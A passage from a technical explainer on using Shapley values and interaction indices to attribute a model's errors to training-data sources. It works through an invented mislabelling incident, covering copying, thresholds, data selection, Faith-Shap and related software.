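| Total | 90 | 35 | 35 | 20 |

The negative dividends correct for double counting, since the first two rows count the same 60 misses twice. They do not mean that any combination of sources prevented misses.

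The last three columns divide each dividend equally among the members of its set, and the totals are the Shapley shares. This works for every game, by the same argument that fixed the shares for the poisoned pond. Each dividend is a small game of its own, which the axioms divide equally among the members of T, and additivity adds up the parts:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{h(T)}{|T|}$$

This argument holds for dividends of any sign or size, so interaction cannot break the axioms. If every set of two or more players has a dividend of zero, there is no interaction, and a player's share equals both the error it causes alone and its removal effect. If any of those sets has a nonzero dividend, these three quantities can differ.

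### Shares and removal effects

Efficiency guarantees that the shares add up to 90, but it does not constrain the removal effects. In the incident, these are 30 for C and 0 for each of A, B and D, a total of 30.

The difference arises because removing a source removes the whole dividend of every set it belongs to, while its share includes only its part of each. The dividends of the sets containing A are 60, −60, 30 and −30, which sum to 0. For C, they are 30, 30 and −30, which sum to 30. Adding up the removal effects therefore counts each pair's dividend twice and the three-source set's dividend three times.

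The results of cleaning several sources at once show that shares are unreliable even for groups of sources.

| Sources cleaned | Sum of their shares | Misses prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 30 |
| A and B | 70 | 90 |
| A and C | 55 | 30 |
| A, B and C | 90 | 90 |

Cleaning both A and B prevents 90 misses, 20 more than their combined shares, because C then has no wrong labels to amplify. Cleaning A and C prevents only 30, because B still supplies the wrong labels. The efficiency axiom guarantees that the number of misses prevented equals the combined shares only in the last row, where the investigator cleans every source that has an effect.

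The sum of a group's shares is more informative when the investigator knows which kind of interaction is present. In a game of pure complementarity, where a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows, every group's shares add up to at least the error the group would cause alone, as *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* notes. By efficiency, they also add up to at most the group's removal effect, so the sum is a lower bound on the error that cleaning the group would prevent. In a game of pure redundancy, where marginal contributions never rise, the sum is an upper bound. The incident has both kinds of interaction, so neither bound is guaranteed, and the investigator has to look up the removal effects in the coalition table.

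### A zero share

The null-player axiom guarantees that D gets zero, because D doesn't change any coalition's error. But a player with a zero share can still affect the error, if it raises the error of some coalitions and lowers that of others so that its average effect is zero. This is why the two inputs in the earlier squared-error example had zero shares.

Training data can behave in the same way. Suppose the developer had used only sources A and E, where E causes 20 misses on its own but reduces the total by 20 when added to A. Then v is 60 for A, 20 for E and 40 for both. E adds 20 misses if it joins first and removes 20 if it joins second, so its share is (20 − 20)/2 = 0, and A gets all 40. An investigator who took the zero to mean that E was irrelevant might tell the developer to clean it, which would raise the misses from 40 to 60.

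If no player ever lowers the error, a zero share proves that a player is null, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are all zero. This is true in the invented incident. But checking the condition requires the marginal contributions, which already show whether a player is null.

Grouping records makes the problem worse. Adding a whole batch of records may leave every coalition's error unchanged because the harm from some records cancels the benefit from others. If the batch is treated as a single player, its Shapley value is zero. Lee and colleagues therefore use a narrower null-player axiom for groups, which guarantees a value of zero only if no subset of the group's records ever changes the error. When they add up the individual records' shares, a batch with no overall effect can get a nonzero value.

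### Equal effects and unequal fault

The symmetry axiom gives A and B equal shares because swapping one for the other never changes the error. The contractor made the labelling mistake and the vendor only copied it, but the value function v contains no information about fault, so this difference doesn't affect their shares.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, consider this a flaw in using the Shapley value to pay data suppliers. They prove that if someone copies every dataset in a collection, the originals and the copies each get half the total value. They also tested this on 100 artificial datasets, using a model whose performance does not change when all the data are duplicated. The original data's share fell to one half after one set of copies and to one third after two.

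An alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, uses records of how the developer built the model. The analyst groups the players by when they entered the process, then averages only over joining orders that respect this sequence. Players within a group can still join in any order. If A comes first, then B, then C, only one order is permitted, and the shares are 60 for A, 0 for B and 30 for C. If A and C instead form the first group and B the second, the shares are 75 for A, 0 for B and 15 for C.

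The method keeps efficiency and linearity, but it applies the symmetry and null player axioms only to coalitions that respect the sequence. A and B are in different groups, so symmetry no longer requires them to get equal shares. B gets zero because it adds nothing once A is present, even though it is not a null player in the full game.

This seems right for payments, since nobody should earn money by reselling data that the developer already has. It is less convincing for harm. The vendor's copy would have caused 60 misses by itself, and the ordered method gives the vendor a share of zero only because somebody else supplied the same faulty records earlier. The result also depends on the order of the batches, and a developer who bought both before training on them together may have no good reason to put one first.

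Zheng and colleagues' argument is stronger when a coalition makes no practical sense. Suppose a dataset adds *a* to a model's score and an audit of its labels then adds *g*. To calculate ordinary Shapley shares, the analyst also needs *x*, the value of the audit without any data. The audit's share is (*g* + *x*)/2, so it depends on a number the analyst has to make up. The invented incident avoids this problem because the investigator replaces absent sources with clean versions, so the resampling list *C* always has records to draw from.

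### Sums, thresholds and ratios

Additivity lets an investigator calculate shares separately for each patient, or for misses and false alarms, and then add them up. This works only when the total error is the sum of the separate errors, which is not true of two common kinds of error measure.

The first is a threshold. Suppose a regulator requires a report when there are more than 75 excess misses, and the investigator wants to divide responsibility for crossing that threshold. The new game assigns 1 to coalitions with more than 75 misses and 0 to the rest. A coalition crosses the threshold only if it contains C and at least one of A and B, so the game has the same structure as the pond example. C gets 2/3, and A and B get 1/6 each. C gets the largest share of the breach even though it had the smallest share of the misses among the three faulty sources. If the threshold were 50, either A or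 B would be enough to cross it, and C would get nothing.

Ratios cause a similar problem when the players can change both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a hospital's model misses 10 of 100 severe cases. A faulty software update then adds 10 misses, and the hospital also takes in 100 more severe cases, all of which the model catches. The miss rate is still 10 per cent. It would have been 20 per cent with the update alone and 5 per cent with the new patients alone. The update's share of the change in the rate is therefore (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 percentage points, and the new patients' share is −7.5. In the game that counts misses, the new patients are a null player and the two causes don't interact, so the interaction comes from dividing by the number of cases.

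All four axioms hold in each of these games, but the shares from one game don't carry over to another. For example, A and B have the largest shares of the misses, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that they are mainly responsible for the breach.

Like Peyton Young, Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, derive the Shapley value without additivity. They replace additivity with two conditions about manipulation and show that the Shapley value is still the only rule that qualifies, except when there are exactly two players. The first condition is that a group cannot gain by lowering its own value while the values of all other coalitions stay the same. The second is that a group cannot gain by shifting value among its members if this leaves its total and every outsider's marginal contributions unchanged.

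Their example divides a company's sales among search, display and email advertising. Some sales come from follow-up emails that a search triggers. If the managers of search and email credit 12 of these sales to email alone, email's share rises by 6 and search's falls by 6, so their joint share stays the same. But if the change also reduces what display adds to email, the joint share of search and email rises by 2. The protection covers only manipulations that don't change the outsiders' contributions. In an incident, two suppliers could not reduce their joint share just by disputing which of them caused the misses they produced together. They might still reduce it by persuading the investigator to define the players differently.

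### Merging, splitting and copying

Each of the four axioms applies only to games with the same players. Additivity, for example, covers two errors divided among the same players, so A and B can receive a total of 70 as separate players but 75 when merged into one.

Suppose the investigator finds more copies of the mislabelled batch. If the extra copies have no effect on the model, the error stays at 90, but C is now more likely to join after at least one copy. With k copies, this happens in k/(k + 1) of all joining orders, so C's share is 30k/(k + 1).

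| Copies of the batch | Share of each copy | Share of all copies | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 15 |
| 2 | 35 | 70 | 20 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 67.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 66 | 24 |

With three copies, C has the same share as each copy, and with four it has the largest share of any player. Someone working down a ranking of sources would then start with C, which does no harm when the labels are right. Yet in every row, cleaning C prevents 30 misses and cleaning all the copies prevents 90.

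Copying has the opposite effect in many data markets. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study games in which a player's marginal contribution never rises as the coalition grows. They prove that a player who copies its data and acts as two players never lowers its total share and may raise it. In their example, a player adds 3 on its own, an average of 2 when it joins one other player, and 1 when it joins both. Its share is 2, but if it copies itself once, the two copies together get 7/3.

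In both cases, a copy makes a difference only if it joins before all the others, so the contributions that count tend to come early, when few other players are present. In Han and colleagues' example, the weights on coalitions of zero, one and two other players change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. This raises the copies' combined total when a player contributes most to small coalitions. The mislabelled batch contributes 60 misses alone but 90 when C is already present, so the same shift lowers its total. A supplier who wanted less blame for this incident would therefore benefit from having the batch counted as several sources.

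Researchers have looked for rules that copying cannot distort. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes an early remedy that reduces the shares of data that resemble other data. The reduced shares no longer add up to the total unless the analyst rescales them. Han and colleagues examine the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight instead of averaging over joining orders. When a player is copied once, the player and its copy together get the same Banzhaf value as the player did alone. In the incident, A and B get 37.5 misses each, and their combined 75 is what they would get as one player. But C gets 22.5, so the total is 97.5 misses when only 90 occurred.

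Van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proves that no rule satisfies efficiency, the null-player axiom and collusion neutrality together. Collusion neutrality requires that merging two players leaves their joint share unchanged. An investigator who insists on efficiency and the null-player axiom therefore has to accept that the shares depend on how the players are defined, whichever rule they use.

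Adding up the shares of individual records, as Lee and colleagues recommend, does not avoid this problem either, because each copied record counts as a new player and can change the values.

Even honest, distinct sources affect one another's shares by their number. Tamine and colleagues prove a result for scores that depend smoothly on the average of the pooled data. As more sources from the same population join, the share of one fixed dataset approaches

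$$\frac{n_i\,c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{1}{I}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{I-1}\right)$$

where I is the number of sources, nᵢ is the size of the dataset, n̄ is the average size of the others, and cᵢ measures how far its data differ from theirs in ways that affect the score. By this formula, going from 10 to 100 sources cuts the share to less than a fifth, even though the dataset itself hasn't changed. A supplier's share from an investigation with a hundred sources is therefore not comparable with its share from one with ten.

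### Using shares to choose data

A developer will probably want to use the shares to decide which data to fix or drop. If there is time to recheck only one source, choosing by highest share means rechecking A or B, and rechecking either one alone prevents no misses. Rechecking C would prevent 30 misses, even though its share is smaller. If there is time to recheck two sources, choosing by highest share selects A and B, which is the best pair.

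*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem is general. If an analyst knows only the shares and assumes nothing about the game, no method for choosing which of two datasets would train the better model can guarantee better results than guessing. For any method, the lowest probability of a correct answer across all games where the first dataset is at least as good, and the lowest across all games where the second is better, add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

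Many games have the same shares because there are far more coalition values than shares. In an example from the paper, three hospitals supply data, and the test set has equal numbers of three kinds of case. In the first version, each hospital has data on a different kind, and a coalition's score is 1/3 times its number of members. In the second, hospitals 1 and 2 both have data on the same two kinds, and hospital 3 has data on the third. Each hospital's share is 1/3 in both versions. In the first version, training on hospitals 1 and 2 scores 2/3, and so does training on hospitals 1 and 3. In the second, hospitals 1 and 2 still score 2/3, but hospitals 1 and 3 score 1.

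This is a worst-case result over all possible games, and real training data may well be easier. Wang and colleagues prove that choosing the data with the highest values is best in two situations. In one, the data consist of good and bad records, and replacing a bad record with a good one never makes the model worse. The analyst can then find the good records by choosing those with the highest values, as long as the number chosen exactly matches the number of good records. This helps explain why Data Shapley found wrong labels so well in Ghorbani and Zou's experiments.

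The other situation is a class of games of the form

$$v(S)=f\Bigl(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Bigr)$$

where each player has a fixed weight wᵢ and f never decreases. Players can interact, because f may be curved or jump at a threshold, but a player with a higher weight is at least as useful in every coalition. Some simple classifiers fit this description when the score is whether they get one test case right. They add up a similarity score for each training record, counted as positive or negative depending on its label, and the sign of the sum decides the answer.

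The invented incident does not belong to this class. B adds more misses than C when no other source is present, but C adds more than B when A is present, and no fixed weights can produce both results. Redundant copies and a source that only amplifies the others are together enough to put a game outside the class.

Wang and colleagues also tested the values on real datasets, with logistic regression as the model. On clean data, the subsets with the highest values did about as well as random subsets, and sometimes worse. When they flipped many of the labels, the selected subsets matched or beat the best of 50,000 random ones. They suggest fitting a game of the special form to the coalitions already computed and checking how well it matches. Across noisy versions of the same dataset, selection worked better when the fit was closer. They are less confident about comparisons between datasets from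 different fields.

Ranking by Shapley share is a reasonable way for an investigator to look for mislabelled records among mostly good ones, but a poor way to choose among a few large sources that duplicate or amplify one another. If there are few enough sources to compute the value of every coalition, the developer can read the best choice from the table of those values.

### Is the equal split a fact about the incident?

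The Shapley value goes beyond what the experiments measured when it splits each dividend equally. In the sixteen training runs, A and C together add 30 misses beyond what they cause separately. The Shapley value assigns 15 of these to A and 15 to C, but the runs don't establish that division.

There is still a good argument for splitting joint effects equally. A joint effect disappears entirely if any member of the set is removed, so the members are interchangeable with respect to it. An investigator who has only the coalition table therefore has no basis for favouring one member over another. A judge may have other information, such as evidence of negligence, and can use it openly in a separate step, as the court did in *Webb*.

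But a lack of grounds for an unequal split is not evidence that the causes contributed equally. Other rules also divide the full 90 misses. If C always joins last, it gets the whole amplification, and the three sources get 30 each. The contractor would probably prefer this split and argue that the labels alone would have caused only 60 misses. If C always joins first, it gets nothing, and A and B get 45 each. Whoever compiled the resampling list could defend this split by arguing that the list is harmless with correct labels. The training runs are the same in all three cases, so they can't be used to decide which split is right.

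Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, make a similar point about input features. They describe two families of rules that satisfy efficiency. The first averages over joining orders with any probabilities, and the second divides each coalition's dividend among its members in any proportions. The Shapley value uses equal probabilities in the first family and equal shares in the second. They regard efficiency as the only axiom that matters for explaining models, and they find it unclear how to interpret an equal division of dividends. They think the choice of game matters more than the choice of rule, because no rule can correct a badly chosen game.

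One of their examples shows that the choice of rule can also matter. A model adds two independent features and ignores a third, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. Under a conditional game, the Shapley shares of the variance in the model's output are 34 per cent for the first feature, 50 per cent for the second and 16 per cent for the ignored one. Proportional marginal effects, another efficient rule, gives 50, 50 and 0. An investigator who wants to know which features the model uses would prefer the second result, though switching to a game that gives ignored features zero would also solve the problem.

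Belahcen and Mussard (2026) object in *Aumann-SHAP* that an equal split ignores how a joint effect builds up. In the model x₁x₂², raising either input alone from 0 to 1 has no effect. When both rise, the whole change of 1 is therefore a joint effect, and an equal split gives each input 1/2. But if both rise gradually at the same rate, and t is their current value, x₁ contributes to the output at a rate of t² and x₂ at a rate of 2t². Adding up these contributions from t = 0 to t = 1 gives 1/3 for x₁ and 2/3 for x₂.

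To calculate such shares, Belahcen and Mussard divide each input's change into small steps and treat every step as a player. They then compute ordinary Shapley shares for the steps and add them up for each input. Their method therefore also satisfies the four axioms, but in a game with more players. The result again depends on how the analyst defines the players, and the 1/3 and 2/3 are correct only if both inputs move at the same rate. In a test on 138 credit applications, the method ranked the features differently from equal splitting in 17 cases. Equal splitting may therefore often be good enough for ranking features, even when the exact shares are disputable.

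Ghorbani and Zou cautioned that Data Shapley's properties may not be desirable in some settings, and they did not propose paying people exactly according to their Shapley values.

| Axiom | What it guarantees | Mistaken reading |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the total error, 90 misses in the incident. | Removing a source, or a group of sources, would reduce the error by its share. Removing A prevents 0 misses, not 35, and removing A and B prevents 90, not 70. |
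| Null player | A source that never changes the error gets zero. | A source with a share of zero has no effect. Source E has a share of zero, but removing it would add 20 misses. |
| Symmetry | Sources with the same effect on every coalition get equal shares. | Sources with equal shares are equally at fault. The contractor made the labelling mistake, and the vendor copied it. |
| Additivity | Shares for separate errors add up to the shares for their sum, with the same players. | Shares carry over to thresholds and ratios, or to merged players. C has 20 of the 90 misses but 2/3 of the breach at 75 misses, and A and B together have 70 as two players but 75 as one. |

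## Measuring and reporting interactions

The four shares in the invented incident don't show that A and B duplicate each other or that C only amplifies them, but readers can work this out from the table of sixteen coalitions. With twenty sources or a hundred input features, the table is too large to read and usually incomplete. An investigator then needs a way to check whether the shares leave out too much, and a short way to report the interactions.

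### Checking whether the shares are enough

The check that needs the least compute is to compare each source's share with its removal effect, which takes one training run per source. The two are equal when sources don't interact, so a gap, such as A's share of 35 and removal effect of 0, shows that they do, unless training noise can explain it. Sources can also interact when the two are equal. Suppose three sources cause no misses alone, 2 misses in any pair and 3 all together. These sources interact, but each has a share of 1 and a removal effect of 1.

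A more thorough check uses every coalition the investigator has measured. Adding up the shares of a coalition's members gives a prediction of its error, and the Shapley shares are the best possible scores for this purpose in a particular sense. As Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) explain in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, of all scores that add up to v(N), the Shapley shares minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq N}\binom{n-2}{s-1}^{-1}\Bigl[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2$$

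With the three sources A, B and C, all the weights equal 1. The shares predict 35 misses for A alone, where the investigator measured 60, and 55 for A and C together, where the investigator measured 90. The squared errors over all coalitions add up to 4,200. Predicting the average number of misses for every coalition would give a total of 9,787.5, so the shares explain 57 per cent of the variation and leave 43 per cent unexplained. If the sources did not interact, the shares would explain all the variation.

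This figure describes the whole game. To find which players are responsible for the interactions, *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) examines each player's marginal contributions separately. Source A adds 60 misses on its own, 90 when it joins C, and 0 when it joins B, with or without C. If all four numbers were the same, A would not interact with B or C.

Write ∇v for the list of all changes in v when one player joins a coalition, and ∇ᵢv for the same list with every change set to zero except those that player i makes. The analyst then looks for a game vᵢ whose own list, ∇vᵢ, comes as close as possible to ∇ᵢv by least squares. The value of vᵢ for the full coalition, minus its value for the empty one, is player i's Shapley share. Whatever the fit leaves over is the Shapley residual:

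$$r_i=\nabla_i v-\nabla v_i$$

The residual relative to the length of ∇ᵢv is 0.51 for A, 0.51 for B, 0.37 for C and zero for D. The residual of a set is the sum of its members' residuals, and it is zero if the set doesn't interact with anything outside it. The relative residual for A and B together is only 0.13, so most of their interaction is with each other.

Kumar and colleagues intend the residual as a warning to be reported with a share. In one of their tests, a decision tree used the light level and the hour to predict whether an office was occupied. For one record, the light reading raised the predicted probability from 0.24 to 0.40 on its own, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01 once the hour was known. These effects nearly cancel, so the light level gets a share of −0.04, and only its large residual shows that it mattered.

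In a conditional game, where the values of absent features depend on the present ones, correlation between features in the data can also produce a residual. Kumar and colleagues show that for the model x₁ + 3x₂, which has no interaction, the residuals grow in proportion to the correlation between the two features. An investigator who wants to know whether the model itself contains interactions should therefore use the interventional game.

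The exact calculation uses every coalition, which limits it to about 20 or 30 players. The length of a residual has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish redundancy from complementarity.

### The interaction between two players

For two players i and j and a coalition T that contains neither, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{ij}(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

The interaction between two input features or sets of training data is the error they add together, minus the sum of what each would add alone. A negative value means they are redundant, and a positive value means they are complementary.

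| Pair | Third source absent | Third source present |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | −60 | −90 |
| A, C | 30 | 0 |
| B, C | 30 | 0 |

A and B overlap more when C is present, because either of them would then cause 90 misses. A and C complement each other only when B is absent, because when B is present, C already has wrong labels to amplify.

An interaction index averages such values over coalitions, but the separate values can also be informative. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2022) treated the pixels of an image as players and grouped the interactions by the size of T. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, ordinary images showed much the same pattern whether they were classified correctly or not. Images that an attacker had subtly altered showed stronger interactions in large coalitions. Images obscured by fog showed weaker interactions in small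 and medium coalitions, probably because the fog breaks up local shapes. An investigator might use such patterns to guess what kind of failure occurred, although each set had only fifty images and another type of classifier behaved differently on ordinary images.

### Why the familiar axioms leave a choice

An interaction index of order two gives a score to every single player and every pair. An index of order k does the same for every set of up to k players. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend the four Shapley axioms to such scores:

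- Linearity works as before, applied to every score.
- Symmetry means that if i and j make the same difference everywhere, replacing i with j in any set leaves the set's score unchanged.
- The null-player axiom gives zero to every set that contains a null player.
- Efficiency requires the scores of all the sets, single players included, to add up to v(N).

When only single players receive credit, these axioms determine a unique attribution, because a joint effect (or Harsanyi dividend) of three players must be split equally among them. If pairs can also receive credit, the effect can be divided among three single players and three pairs. Symmetry requires each single player to get the same fraction x and each pair the same fraction y, and efficiency requires 3x + 3y = 1. Infinitely many choices of x and y satisfy this, so a unique index requires an additional condition.

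| Index of order two | Fraction for each single player | Fraction for each pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| n-SII | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the incident, the only joint effect of three sources is the −30 for A, B and C. The efficient indices differ only in how they allocate those 30 misses.

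### The Shapley interaction index

Grabisch and Roubens proposed the Shapley interaction index in 1999. For a set S of s players, it is a weighted average of the interaction among them:

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{(n-s-t)!\,t!}{(n-s+1)!}\,\Delta_S(T)$$

where t is the size of T, and Δ_S extends the definition for pairs to sets of any size. For single players it gives the ordinary Shapley shares.

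Its extra condition is the recursive axiom, which links a pair's score to shares in three smaller games. The score is the pair's share in a game where they are merged into a single player, minus the share each member gets in a game without the other. A and B get 75 misses when merged, and each also gets 75 without the other, so their score is 75 − 75 − 75 = −75. For A and C, the same calculation gives 60 − 30 − 15 = 15.

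The index does not satisfy efficiency, meaning its values don't sum to the 90 misses. The individual shares alone sum to 90, and the pair values add −75 + 15 + 15 = −45, so the total is 45, which doesn't correspond to anything in the incident.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that the scores can be badly inflated. If a loss of 1 occurs only when all n players are present, the pair scores add up to n/2. The scores can also hide interaction. One of their examples is a majority vote. With three voters, it has the same structure as Paul's car, which any two of the three people could push over the curb. The interaction between two people is d if the third is absent and −d if the third is present, because either of them would then have been enough. The average is zero for every pair, although nobody could have moved the car alone.

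### Shapley-Taylor, n-SII and Faith-Shap

Dhamdhere and colleagues restore efficiency and replace the recursive axiom with a distribution rule, under which a joint effect never goes to a smaller set unless that set has the maximum size k. At order two, each single player gets exactly v({i}), the error it causes alone. A pair gets

$$I^{ST}(ij)=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\binom{n-1}{t}^{-1}\Delta_{ij}(T)$$

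This is the average interaction when the players join in random order and T consists of those who join before both i and j. In the incident, the index splits the −30 equally among the three pairs. The pair A and B gets −60 − 10 = −70, and each of the other pairs gets 30 − 10 = 20. For Paul's car, the single scores are zero and each pair gets d/3, so the index attributes the whole loss to cooperation.

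The drawback is that the single scores ignore what a player contributes alongside others, so the pair scores have to account for it. Tsai and colleagues illustrate this with eleven people working on a task that takes at least two. In any group of two or more, each person adds 1 to the output and each pair subtracts 0.1 through friction, so all eleven together produce 5.5. Each person's single score is zero because nobody can produce anything alone. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to the total output, so the 55 pairs get 0.1 each. The index therefore gives every pair a positive interaction, even though each pair's friction reduces output.

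The Faith-Shap index extends the least-squares property of the Shapley shares. It chooses the scores for single players and pairs that together best predict the value of every coalition, using the same weights as before and matching v(N) exactly. Among indices that are best fits of this kind, only Faith-Shap satisfies all four extended axioms. In the example of the eleven workers, it gives each worker about 0.95 and each pair about −0.09, close to the true values of 1 and −0.1.

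n-SII, short for n-Shapley Values, starts from the Shapley interaction index and corrects the double counting. (The n is the order of the index, not the number of players.) Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, define it recursively, adding larger sets one order at a time and adjusting the smaller ones. At order two, the pairs keep their scores, and each player gives up half the score of every pair it belongs to:

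$$\Phi_i=\phi_i-\frac12\sum_{j\neq i}I(ij)$$

For A this gives 35 − ½(−75 + 15) = 65, and for C it gives 20 − ½(15 + 15) = 5. Faith-Shap gives the same results for this incident because no joint effect involves more than three sources. If four sources had a joint effect, n-SII would assign 1/3 of it to each pair and Faith-Shap would assign 3/10.

| Index of order two | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | Total |
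|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 35 | 35 | 20 | −75 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 60 | 60 | 0 | −70 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| n-SII | 65 | 65 | 5 | −75 | 15 | 15 | 90 |
| Faith-Shap | 65 | 65 | 5 | −75 | 15 | 15 | 90 |

A best fit can also mislead. For Paul's car, n-SII and Faith-Shap give each person d/3 and each pair zero, as if the three had caused the damage independently. The warning sign is again a poor fit. These scores leave a third of the variation unexplained, and adding the pairs doesn't reduce that share.

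Requiring a best fit does not determine a single index either. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the pairwise version of n-SII is also a best fit, with slightly different weights on the coalitions. They consider it a disadvantage that Faith-Shap's scores change with the chosen maximum order. The single scores in n-SII change too, but the underlying Shapley interaction index does not.

### Choosing what to report

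All four indices give the same interaction signs. A and B are redundant, and C complements each of them. An investigator can report these signs without justifying a choice of index. The sizes need more care, because C's own score is 0, 5 or 20 depending on the index.

The Shapley interaction index suits an investigator who wants to keep the ordinary shares and add a measure of how strongly each pair overlaps, but its scores do not divide up the error. Shapley-Taylor best matches the statement that C does no harm alone, because its single scores are errors the investigator measured. n-SII and Faith-Shap give the closest summary of the whole coalition table in this case, but the 5 misses they assign to C come from the fit, and C alone did not cause 5 misses in any training run.

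With pairs included, the scores also predict the effect of cleaning much better. To predict the effect of cleaning one source, the investigator adds its own score to the scores of all pairs that contain it. For two sources, the investigator adds their totals but counts their joint score only once.

| Sources cleaned | Misses prevented | Predicted by the shares alone | Predicted by Shapley-Taylor | Predicted by n-SII or Faith-Shap |
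|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| A and B | 90 | 70 | 90 | 85 |
| A and C | 30 | 55 | 30 | 25 |

Faith-Shap is never off by more than 5 misses and leaves 1.5 per cent of the variation unexplained, compared with 3.1 per cent for Shapley-Taylor and 43 per cent for the shares alone. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, found a similar pattern across several machine learning applications. Adding pairs to the single shares improved the fit considerably, but when larger interactions dominated, the fit stayed poor until higher-order terms were included.

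The choice of index makes no difference if the order is high enough. At order three, Shapley-Taylor, n-SII and Faith-Shap all give the Harsanyi dividends of the incident, which reproduce every coalition's value exactly. The investigator can publish the dividends when there are four sources, but a full list would be unreadable with many more. A report limited to pairs should name the index, its order and the proportion of variation it leaves unexplained.

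The investigator should choose both the game and the index in advance. Otherwise, whoever compiled the resampling list could argue for Shapley-Taylor, which gives C nothing, and the contractor could argue for the ordinary Shapley shares, which give C 20.

### Software and the cost of many players

Investigators can compute these formulas with existing software. The widely used SHAP package computes interactions only between pairs of features, and only for models made of decision trees. Bordt and von Luxburg's nshap package computes several of the indices. The 2024 version of the Python package shapiq computes 18 indices and related quantities exactly if the user supplies the value of every coalition, and it has estimators for games with too many coalitions. Muschalik and colleagues recommend n-SII as a default and warn that users may misread the scores if they choose the wrong index for their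 application.

The package accepts any game, so an investigator can enter the errors of retrained models as easily as the outputs for altered inputs. The best estimator differs between the two. In a comparison on 100 games, estimators that group coalitions by size did best at dividing a model's performance among data, because the amount of training data itself affects performance. For explaining single predictions by their features, methods based on the least-squares fit did better. (Fitting interactions can be useful even to someone who wants only the single shares, and *PolySHAP* (2026) estimates them in this way.)

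Calculating the interaction indices exactly requires the same 2ⁿ coalition values as the ordinary shares, so no further coalitions need evaluating once the table is complete. With a hundred players, even listing the scores is difficult, because there are 4,950 pairs and about 79 million sets of up to five players.

Methods for such cases assume that only a few interactions matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) hides random subsets of a language model's input and records the output each time. It then trains a model made of many small decision trees to predict the output from the subset, and calculates the interactions from the trees. An earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 runs of the language model to find interactions of up to five among 100 players. ProxySPEX gets equally accurate results with about a tenth as many.

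Trees work well here because large interactions usually come with smaller ones among the same players. This was true more than 80 per cent of the time in two tests. When it isn't true, the trees may miss the interaction, and Butler and colleagues caution that the results might then not represent the model's reasoning.

In training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the method found redundant near-duplicates and images of different classes that moved the boundary between those classes only when used together. But evaluating each coalition of training images requires training a new model, so even a few thousand evaluations may take too much computation.

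### Predicting untested coalitions

An investigator who can do only some of the training runs can try to predict the results of the rest. A datamodel is a statistical model that takes the list of data groups in a training set and predicts how a model trained on them will behave. The usual kind is linear and gives each group a fixed effect, so it can't represent redundancy or complementarity. A datamodel with a term for every possible interaction would need as many terms as there are coalitions.

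Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, represent many interactions with few numbers by multiplying simple factors. In one version, called TNDM-CP, the prediction for a coalition S of d groups is

$$\hat v(S)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}\bigl(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j\bigr)$$

where z_j is 1 if group j is present and 0 if it is absent. The analyst trains models on a sample of coalitions, fits the α and β to the results, and uses further coalitions to choose R, the number of products. A second version, TNDM-TT, links the groups in a chain of small matrices, so its accuracy depends on the order in which the analyst lists them.

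The invented incident needs only two products:

$$v(S)=(60+30z_C)-(60+30z_C)(1-z_A)(1-z_B)$$

If the investigator found twenty copies of the mislabelled batch instead of two, the game would have more than two million non-zero dividends. The formula would still have two products, but the second would have eighteen more factors.

Heidari and colleagues prove that interactions of this kind arise naturally when a model has to combine facts. Suppose a model answers a query correctly exactly when its training data contain k separate facts, each in a different group. The score for that query is the product of k of the z's, which is a k-way interaction. The average score over m such queries has at most m product terms, though some may involve very many groups. Similarly, if a model can give a dangerous answer only by combining facts from five suppliers, the harm is a five-way interaction, which a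 report limited to pairs can only approximate.

Heidari and colleagues tested the method on a task with 24 data groups. For each query, a small model had to apply three relations in turn, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Groups that covered the same relation were redundant, while those that covered different relations were complementary. To fit the datamodels, they trained models on at most 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible coalitions of groups.

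| Datamodel | Prediction error after 512 runs | Prediction error after 1,024 runs | Error in predicting joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| With pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Smooth curve (radial basis functions) | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.100 |
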